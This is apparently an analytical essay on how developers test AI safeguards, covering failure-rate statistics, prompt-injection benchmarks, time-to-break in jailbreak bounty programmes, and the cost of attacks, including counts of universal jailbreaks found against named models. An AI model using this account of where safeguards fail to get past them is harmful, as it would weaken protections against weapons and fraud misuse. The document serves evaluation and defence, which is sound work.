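The formula also counts a single success as defeat. That is right for a universal jailbreak or an agent that gives away a password, but too strict if the attacker needs dozens of answers and a separate jailbreak for each. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries can expect one success on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. In practice, attackers usually learn something from the first success that helps with the next, so a developer should be cautious about relying on that low probability.

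### How many tests a low rate needs

A safeguard that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of passing all *n* tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

For the example assistant, the bound must fall to about 0.002%, which takes about 145,000 tests without a failure. If the safeguard fails once, the developer needs about 229,000 tests in total. A developer who fixes the weakness has a new safeguard and, strictly, should restart the count. The test is also hard for good safeguards to pass. A safeguard whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of completing the 145,000 tests without a failure, and it would need a rate about a quarter of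 the limit to have an even chance.

The developer could instead simulate about 145 serious attempts of 1,000 tries each. If all of them failed, the test would support the same claim with the same total number of tries. Only the attempts would then have to be independent, not the tries within each one.

The rule helps interpret published results that report zero failures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones users will meet, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%.

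### Why real tries do not fit the formula

Safeguard failures cluster, so an attacker who tries repeatedly is less likely to succeed at least once than if each try were independent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's pre-release tests, describes an automated attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan, that made 200 tries at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of the tries succeeded. If the tries had been independent, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in nearly all 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in only 27. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same pattern for an older model. The chance that an attack had succeeded was 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, whereas independence would predict 38% after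 ten and 99% after a hundred.

Clustering of this kind helps the defender. If the average success rate per try is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is at most n × p, even if the tries depend on one another. A developer whose true rate is 0.002% per try can therefore assume that at most 2% of 1,000-try attempts succeed. The harder problem is that *p* depends on the attacker.

Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the new version's success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, up from 2.68%, and it succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. Anthropic also reasons that a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets 200 tries unnoticed. But the weaker attacker had the same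 advantages, so these don't explain the difference between the two results.

A test set can also miss the settings where a model is weak, and a failure rate averaged across settings can misrepresent each of them. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection in a constrained coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 tries, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

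A large company can afford to run 145,000 automated tests, but 145,000 variations on attacks the developer already knows may contain little information about attacks invented later.

### Errors by the grader

Nobody reads 145,000 replies, so developers usually have another AI model grade them. If the grader catches a share *s* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless replies, the measured rate is

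p × s + (1 − p) × f.

When failures are very rare, most of the replies a grader flags are false alarms. Suppose the example assistant's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. In 145,000 tests it would flag about 3 real failures and 145 harmless replies, so the measured rate would be about fifty times too high. People can correct this by reading the 148 flagged transcripts.

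Successful attacks that the grader misses are harder to correct for, because they are among the nearly 145,000 replies it passed. If the grader misses one in five, the number of clean tests needed rises to about 181,000, but the developer has to know the miss rate to make this adjustment. Measuring that rate requires a collection of known successful attacks, and few attacks succeed against a strong safeguard.

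Appeals to human judges help with only some of these errors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a system in which AI judges gave quick verdicts and human experts heard appeals. Participants had reason to appeal only when a judge rejected their attack, so wrongly accepted attacks were unlikely to be appealed. The researchers applied a stricter AI judge before turning the successful attacks into a benchmark.

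Grading is more reliable when success is an action that software can check. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside the test environment checks whether the injected instruction took effect. Judging whether a set of laboratory instructions would work is much harder, and an AI grader may be unable to do it. Mistakes in the set-up can matter too. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the model reason before it answered.

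### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced the problem of proving very low failure rates long before AI companies did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that it is often impossible to demonstrate that critical software meets its requirements, even when it may meet them. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate reason for the paper was a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems.

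Their central argument is about how little a clean record proves. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, so that every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After *n* tests without a failure, the chance that the next *m* also pass is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has roughly even odds of running for another. To be confident that it would run for a billion hours without failing, one would need to watch it for longer than that. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar products, could strengthen a claim somewhat but could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

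By this formula, the developer of the example assistant needs about 48,000 clean tests before the chance that the next 1,000-try attempt succeeds falls to 2%. The rule of three gives a higher figure, 145,000, because it requires 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate, while this formula averages over all the failure rates the assessor still considers possible. The average is arguably enough for a budget set in expected deaths, but the result then depends more on the assessor's starting beliefs.

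Both numbers are achievable. The argument becomes more serious for an assistant that could cause an epidemic. With 10,000 deaths per success, the limit on serious attempts was 0.02%, and the rule of three requires about 15 million clean tests, or nearly 150 million if there are 200 such attempts a year. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, while another part acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

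One family of replies, conservative Bayesian inference, tries to make use of other evidence without inventing more belief than the evidence supports. The assessor states only a limited belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit. The calculation then fills in everything else in the least favourable way. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at a tenth of the limit and the other 10% sits just above the limit, where a clean run is hardest to tell from the good case. If θ is the initial confidence, *ε* the lower rate and *b* the limit, the confidence after *n* clean tests is at least

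θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For the example assistant, the rule of three requires 145,000 tests without a failure to reach 95% confidence. Starting with 90% confidence reduces that number to about 40,000, and starting with 80% reduces it to about 84,000. Starting with 50% raises it to about 158,000.

The reduction in testing thus comes almost entirely from the initial belief. A valve manufacturer can support such a belief with years of records from similar valves. An AI developer has much less evidence, and it is discouraging. In the 2025 agent competition, attackers repeatedly got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour they targeted. The calculation also assumes, as Littlewood and Strigini's does, that tests resemble later use, but attackers deliberately choose inputs that the tests missed.

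### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. A test can therefore estimate the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour, rather than only recording a pass or a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict how a model will behave across many more prompts.

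Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts, typically 100 to 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score of, say, the most dangerous prompt in 100,000.

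The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The far tail of many distributions follows this pattern, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The forecasts also give the chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* different prompts, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt works often.

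They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using an AI model to write 100,000 prompts for each. When they forecast the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% did. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

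This is impressive for events that never occurred in the sample, but a factor of ten is a lot for an acceptance criterion. If the example assistant failed in 0.02% of tries instead of 0.002%, 18% of serious attempts would succeed instead of 2%.

The grading was also simple. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that is quick to compute. A smaller test on complete replies counted a reply as useful if it contained a keyword for the substance, so it could count unhelpful replies that mentioned the word and miss helpful ones that didn't. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, so the simulated attackers did not adapt. They acknowledge that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model.

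*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a similar problem in small models. One of its methods searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the effect of searching. Another extrapolates from the model's internal scores. Both beat random sampling, and the search method did better, but both require a formal description of where the inputs come from, which nobody has for future attackers.

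Forecasting seems more useful after release than before. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and estimating how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Real traffic includes current attacks, which reduces the mismatch between test and use.

### Prompt injection, where developers use rates most

Success rates are a better measure for prompt injection than for most other attacks. The attacker plants text in a web page or an email and often can't see how the agent responds, so they learn more slowly. One text can reach many agents, and many of the resulting harms, such as an unauthorised payment, can be valued in money.

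The first large body of data came from the 2025 competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. It ran from 8 March to 6 April and offered $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* instead reports success rates per user session, which average 12.7%. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and direct requests from the user succeeded in 5.7%.

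Gray Swan and the institute then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. One try elicited between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and for most models ten tries elicited close to 100%. These rates are high partly because the researchers had kept only attacks that worked. More worryingly, attacks carried over from one model to another, especially those that had beaten the more robust models, so the same attack may defeat several companies' safeguards. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break, so a developer can't expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

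Rates have fallen a long way since. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from later competitions. The figures are the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of tries:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
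| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was work through a graphical interface, where its 15-try rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

These numbers depend on the version of the test. The Decoder gave Opus 5's 15-try rate on the Gray Swan test as 2.0% when the model came out, but the September figure is 4.8%. Between the two, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began to include cases where a classifier hands a request to an older model. Opus 5 would have met a 3% threshold on the earlier figure but not on the later one. Fixed tests can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness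 evaluations, meaning their scores are too close to perfect to show further progress.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to plan for the failures that safeguards do not prevent. Its guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases, which programmers can prevent by keeping commands separate from data. A language model does not separate the two, and the NCSC calls it "inherently confusable". No product can fully remove the risk, so the designer should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the agent can call. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC recommends ordinary software controls that limit what the agent can do. The NCSC adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining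 risk.

This advice shifts attention from the failure rate to the damage per failure. An agent that can read a customer's email but cannot send anything out does far less damage at a failure rate of 1% than an agent with access to a bank account does at 0.1%.

### Where a rate threshold works

Failure-rate thresholds work best for harms that are small, frequent and recoverable. If a hypothetical email agent receives a million hostile messages a year and each successful attack costs $200 to put right, a failure rate of 0.1% costs the developer $200,000 a year. If testing understated the rate by a factor of three, the developer would pay another $400,000, but it would see the refund requests within weeks and could correct the estimate. The developer of the example assistant would get no such warning, because its risk budget allows one added attack in 500 years.

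Failure-rate thresholds also suit attacks that stay the same. Once a developer knows about an attack, it can rerun that attack against every new version and require a failure rate close to zero. This is worth doing because criminals reuse methods that work, though it provides little evidence about new attacks.

Comparing versions is a third good use, if the attacks, grader and settings are identical. Even then, the result may hold only for one attacker. Gray Swan's weaker coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of tries against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, so Opus 5 looked safer. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of tries against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5, which reversed the order. In both tests, Anthropic's classifiers had passed most of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through that older model. Testing Fable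 5.1 alone would therefore not have measured the system that customers use.

For rare catastrophes, an attack success rate is better evidence for rejecting a safeguard than for approving one. If testers get past the example assistant's safeguard once in every 500 tries, across many different tasks, its developer can be fairly sure that it can't meet the 2% limit. If 145,000 known attacks all fail, the developer still doesn't know what a skilled person with a new idea could do in a month.

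## Thresholds on how long the safeguard takes to break

Time-to-break is the working time needed to defeat a safeguard. It addresses more directly what a skilled person could do in a month. Safe makers already sell their products by this measure. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they resist specified tools.

For the TL-15 rating, two skilled testers attack the door for 15 minutes with drills, grinding points and pressure-applying devices, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. Only time when a tool is on the safe counts toward the 15 minutes. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The retailer Safe and Vault Store says the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand. TL-30 doubles the time and allows power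 saws. The highest class that UL (2009) lists is TXTL-60X6, for safes that resist tools, torches and explosives on the body as well as the door.

### Delay needs a response

Delaying an intruder is useful only if someone comes to stop them. A TL-15 safe in an empty building with no alarm just delays the theft by about 15 minutes. The American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* therefore advises that the total delay at a site should equal the guards' response time. The total is the time to get through each barrier plus the time to move between barriers, counted from when a sensor detects the intruder, so it excludes the time spent climbing a fence before reaching the first sensor.

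The security consultant Winn Schwartau brought this reasoning to computer networks under the name "time-based security", which Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out for practitioners. The rule is

P > D + R,

where *P* is the time the protection lasts, *D* the time to detect an attack and *R* the time to respond. Schwartau gives the example of robbers who smash a jeweller's window. The glass holds them up for no time at all, the alarm takes a second to notice and the police take two minutes to arrive. The store's whole defence is those 121 seconds, and the robbers plan to be gone before they are up.

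For an AI safeguard, *P* includes the time-to-break and the time the attacker then needs to get useful help from the model. As with the fence, only the time after detection counts. If a burst of blocked requests alerts the developer early, most of the attacker's search remains, and closing the account may end it. If the search goes unnoticed, the developer can respond only during the time the attacker takes to exploit the finished jailbreak.

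Suppose an attacker breaks the example assistant's safeguard after 40 hours of unnoticed work and then needs the assistant's help for 60 days (all figures here are invented). If the developer takes 10 days to notice the break and 5 more to patch it, the attacker loses access with three quarters of the project left to do. If the attacker needed only one day of help, the patch would come two weeks too late, even though the time-to-break is still 40 hours.

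A developer can measure *D* and *R* by running drills, since both depend largely on its own staff and systems. *P* is harder to measure. IT World Canada quotes Schwartau as warning that "we do not know the value of protection" and so cannot fully trust it in any environment. UL can attack a sample of the same steel door that customers will buy, using the tools burglars are likely to bring, but AI companies have to estimate how long a safeguard will last against methods that may not exist yet.

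### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert searched each system for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to comply with a high proportion of requests related to biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers find. It has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

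The fortyfold increase comes from one test of each model, and the tests involved different tasks. The expert testing the first model took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the expert testing the second took seven hours to develop a new attack. If the new jailbreak leaked and the developer did not fix it, the next attacker might need only ten minutes as well. The institute also cautions that the measure counts compliance, and a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

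Xander Davies, who works on these tests, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model withstood attack for about 5 hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. Companies had concentrated their effort on a narrow set of requests, and a classifier trained to recognise questions about pathogens may do nothing about fraud. A time-to-break figure is therefore close to meaningless without the kind of harm it applies to.

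Differences between companies persisted into 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a study that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

### Anthropic's crowds

Anthropic has tested its classifiers by offering large groups of people prizes for breaking them. In the first exercise, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports described such a jailbreak, though nine described jailbreaks that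 got more than six questions answered to that standard. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

One report at first seemed to succeed. Anthropic traced this to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a criterion for a deployed system should count such a case as a break, since the attacker gets the extra text whichever component failed.

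In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline because its inventor had to feed in parts of one answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions. The four winners shared $55,000.

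Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested the successor system against an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. After 30 hours, one participant found a "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that answers more than five of the eight. The verdict of "no universal jailbreak" depends on requiring all eight, and this attack arguably was a universal jailbreak under the paper's own majority definition.

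Earlier versions had done worse. Participants found four jailbreaks that got the older design to answer every question, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one that did the same on an intermediate design, after 100 hours. A second intermediate design survived its bounty programme, but a more capable group of experts outside the programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

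In these exercises, "time-to-break" could mean either the hours worked by the successful person or the total hours worked by everyone, including those who found nothing. For the 2026 system, the first was 30 hours and the second was 1,736. The UK institute's 7 hours is the first kind of number, and the public demonstration's 3,700 hours is the second. Comparing those two figures would make Anthropic's safeguard look about 500 times stronger without any evidence that it is.

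### Reading the hours

Suppose breaks occur at a constant rate, with an average of *T* hours of attack per break. The chance of seeing no break in *H* hours is then

e^(−H/T).

Setting this to 5% gives T ≈ H/3, which is the rule of three with hours in place of tries. A thousand hours without a break are compatible with a true average as low as about 330 hours between breaks. If the public spends 10,000 hours attacking the model in its first week on sale, up to about 30 breaks would be consistent with the same evidence.

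Observing one break is not much more informative than observing none. With one observed break, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of breaks runs from 0.0253 to 5.57. Dividing the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration by those numbers gives an average of between about 660 and 146,000 hours per break.

| Exercise | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks (one technique, every question) | Average hours per break that fit the result |
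|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty programme | 4,720 | 0 | About 1,600 or more |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | About 660 to 146,000 |
| Successor system, 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | About 580 or more |

The hours are uncertain too. Anthropic estimated the 4,720 hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' reports of how long they had worked, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The low end would reduce the 1,600 in the table to about 1,100. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on these reports may inflate the total.

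The ranges overlap too much to rank the three systems, even if the questions and participants had been the same. Cunningham and colleagues instead rely mainly on the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries and the 2026 system had 1 in 198,000, a rate almost four times lower. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but a developer whose criterion was "better than the last version, with 95% confidence" could not yet say that it had passed.

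Suppose each serious attempt on the example assistant includes 100 hours of work on the safeguard. By the same formula, the safeguard must take at least 4,800 hours to break on average to keep the share of successful attempts to about 2%. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes about 14,500 hours of testing without a successful break, three times the length of Anthropic's first bounty programme.

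### Attackers learn

A constant rate means that an attacker is no more likely to succeed in the hundredth hour than in the first. It also means that 1,000 people working for one hour each are as likely to break the safeguard as one person working for 1,000 hours. Neither is plausible for a task that people get better at.

The public demonstration is evidence against it. All four people who passed all the questions finished in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. The prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may be part of the explanation, since they probably drew in more effort. But participants also had to work out how the safeguard behaved before they could defeat it.

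When attackers learn as they go, a short test makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success within the first 10 hours. If the rate of success stays constant, the chance within 100 hours is 40%. A common way to model a changing rate is to write the chance of no success by time *t* as e^(−(t/s)^k), where *s* sets the time scale and *k* = 1 gives the constant rate. With *k* = 2, the rate rises steadily as the attacker gains experience, and the chance within 100 hours is 99%, but a 10-hour test cannot distinguish this case from a constant rate.

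The hours per person matter as much as the total. Active participants in the first bounty programme averaged about 26 hours each, and those in the public demonstration about 11. The successful attacks on the older design took 27 hours on average, so a typical participant in the demonstration may have stopped before then. Some people worked much longer than average, but their number cannot be worked out from a published total.

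The rate can also fall, because people in a crowd tend to try the same well-known ideas first. Once those have failed, further hours from similar people add little. Either way, the total is a poor summary, so a developer should publish how long each tester worked and when each break came.

As with tries, the developer of the example assistant could avoid the assumption by testing 145 whole attempts, which here means giving 145 testers 100 hours each. If none of them breaks the safeguard, the 2% limit holds with 95% confidence, however fast people learn within their 100 hours. This result depends on the testers working independently and resembling real attackers, and the resemblance is much harder to achieve than the independence.

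### Whose hours?

UL can compare a TL-15 safe made this year with one made ten years ago because it specifies the tools, the number of testers and what counts as an opening. AI red teams have no agreed equivalent of these rules, and several test conditions can change the measured hours to break a safeguard by a large factor.

How long a safeguard takes to break depends partly on the attacker's skill. The UK institute's times are for experts, and it expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. Anthropic's first group ranged from university professors and professional red-teamers to motivated newcomers, so any hour in that group's total could be an expert's or a newcomer's.

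Testers often have better access than criminals. Anthropic told its bounty hunters how the system was built and gave government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, seeing the scores helped the testers refine their attacks and find weaknesses faster. In the public demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out, which takes much longer and may be dangerous. An hour of testing under these conditions probably corresponds to many hours of real attack.

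Account bans have a similar effect. A bounty programme has to let people trigger the classifiers repeatedly, because it pays them to do so. On a commercial service, an attacker who did the same could lose the account and have to spend time getting another. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, whereas in normal operation it could have updated them as soon as it noticed a new technique.

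Pay can have the opposite effect. In the first programme, an answer earned the reward if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to seek more, though someone with a serious purpose would not stop at half the instructions. Anthropic admits that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks, and it later raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for more detailed answers. Prior knowledge also shortens the work, as the ten-minute result shows, and a tester who has spent a year on one company's classifiers starts well ahead of a newcomer.

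Automated search has since cut the human time needed, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also use automation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single GPU. There is no way to convert those hours into hours of human effort. AI Frontiers reports that even after that search, a universal jailbreak got the flagship GPT-5.6 model to assist with cyberattacks.

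A threshold of "100 hours" therefore needs a description of the attacker almost as detailed as UL's list of tools. It should give the testers' experience, their access, the software and computing they may use, whether bans apply, and how many questions they have to get answered. The developer also has to update the description as attackers' tools improve, because a criterion written in early 2025 for people typing prompts by hand would now describe the wrong attacker.

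### When delay is enough

Time-to-break suits harms that take a long time to carry out, on a service whose developer watches for misuse and can change the safeguard. Making a biological weapon with the help of a hosted model fits reasonably well if the project takes months and the attacker has to keep asking new questions. The developer can then set the threshold from its own response time. If drills show that the developer needs two weeks to detect and patch a jailbreak, the attacker's remaining work has to take longer than two weeks, with a margin for the wide ranges above. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses a one-month response window.

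These thresholds work less well when the harm is quick. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction can send money to a stranger in seconds, so the transfer is complete by the time anyone responds. Information falls in between, because a patch stops further answers but cannot take back the ones already given. A jailbreak that extracts a complete set of instructions in one evening therefore defeats the standard even if the developer fixes it the next morning.

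The standard does not work for models with released weights, which anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute points out that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. Detection and response then take forever, so no finite protection time can be long enough. The same would apply to a stolen copy of a closed model.

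The institute does see some value in delay even without patching. As the cost of building a model with a given ability falls, somebody will eventually offer that ability without safeguards. Strong protection on the leading models keeps the ability from becoming cheap and widely available as soon, and governments and others can use this "adaptation buffer" to strengthen their defences. The buffer's length depends mostly on how soon a comparable unguarded model appears, so a developer can't estimate it from the hours red-teamers take to break its own model's safeguards.

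## Thresholds on what an attack costs

Expert labour, rented processors and replacement accounts all cost money, so a developer can add them up and ask whether anyone would pay the total. An attack is not worth making when

C > p × V,

where *C* is what the attacker spends, *p* is the chance of success and *V* is what success is worth to the attacker. For someone who would lose $100,000 if caught, a 5% chance of that adds $5,000 to *C*.

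The hypothetical email agent falls for 0.1% of hostile messages and loses $200 each time. If the thief keeps the $200, each message brings in 20 cents on average. If a message costs one cent to send, the developer can remove the profit by cutting the failure rate twentyfold, to 0.005%, or, probably more easily, by capping each payment at $10.

Some attacks are barely profitable. Anthropic describes a simulation in which AI agents searched 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, for unknown flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 found exploits worth $3,694 at a cost of $3,476, so an extra cost of eight cents per contract would have eliminated the profit.

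Dividing both sides of the condition by *p* gives C/p > V, which compares the average cost of one success with its value. A low success rate is no protection if each try is cheap. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a network intrusion task that a model completed in 4.16% of runs, or one in 24, at an expected cost of $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a task as practically solved.

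### Earlier ways to price a break

Cryptographers call the computing effort needed to break a system its work factor. Finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility takes about 2^127 tries on average, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the defender. AI developers have no equivalent way to increase an attacker's work. This estimate also holds only if no shortcut exists. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts in the standard ciphers, while people may have spent only a few weeks attacking a new classifier.

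In the early 2000s the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the market price of finding a new way to break it. A company would publicly offer a reward for a flaw. While nobody claims the reward, the price is presumably higher than the reward, and once somebody does, the reward is an upper limit on the price. Anthropic offered $15,000 in its first bounty programme for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, and nobody won it in two months. By Schechter's reasoning, the price of such a jailbreak was above $15,000 for the people who took part. An unclaimed reward is imperfect evidence, because someone with a better offer from a criminal might have stayed away.

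The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, measures the difficulty of an attack in points instead of money. Evaluators calculate an attack's "attack potential" by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, product access and equipment it requires. In version 3.1 of the method, work of up to a day scores 0, up to a month scores 4, and an expert's skill adds 6. Public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment add nothing. If the easiest attack scores below 10, the product gets no rating for resistance.

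On this scale, the universal jailbreak that took the UK AI Security Institute's expert seven hours would score about 6, assuming no inside knowledge. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-protected models. A few weeks of expert work would score 10, just enough for the lowest rating. The scale was designed for other products, but it is useful for showing that weeks of resistance is not much by their standards.

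### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is the most systematic attempt to put dollar prices on jailbreaks. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 attack variants against the flagship models of four companies. They built the variants from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. These components can form more than 100 million combinations. A computer picked 1,000 of the variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

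The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every variant on every request would have been too expensive, so each variant went through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. It had to work on at least half of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it ran on all 72, and counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

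The early stages probably discarded few good jailbreaks. A variant that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | From 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

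Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random variants were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The dollar figures cover only the random search and exclude labour.

Some models gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the team made each of 180 technical requests ten times, Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

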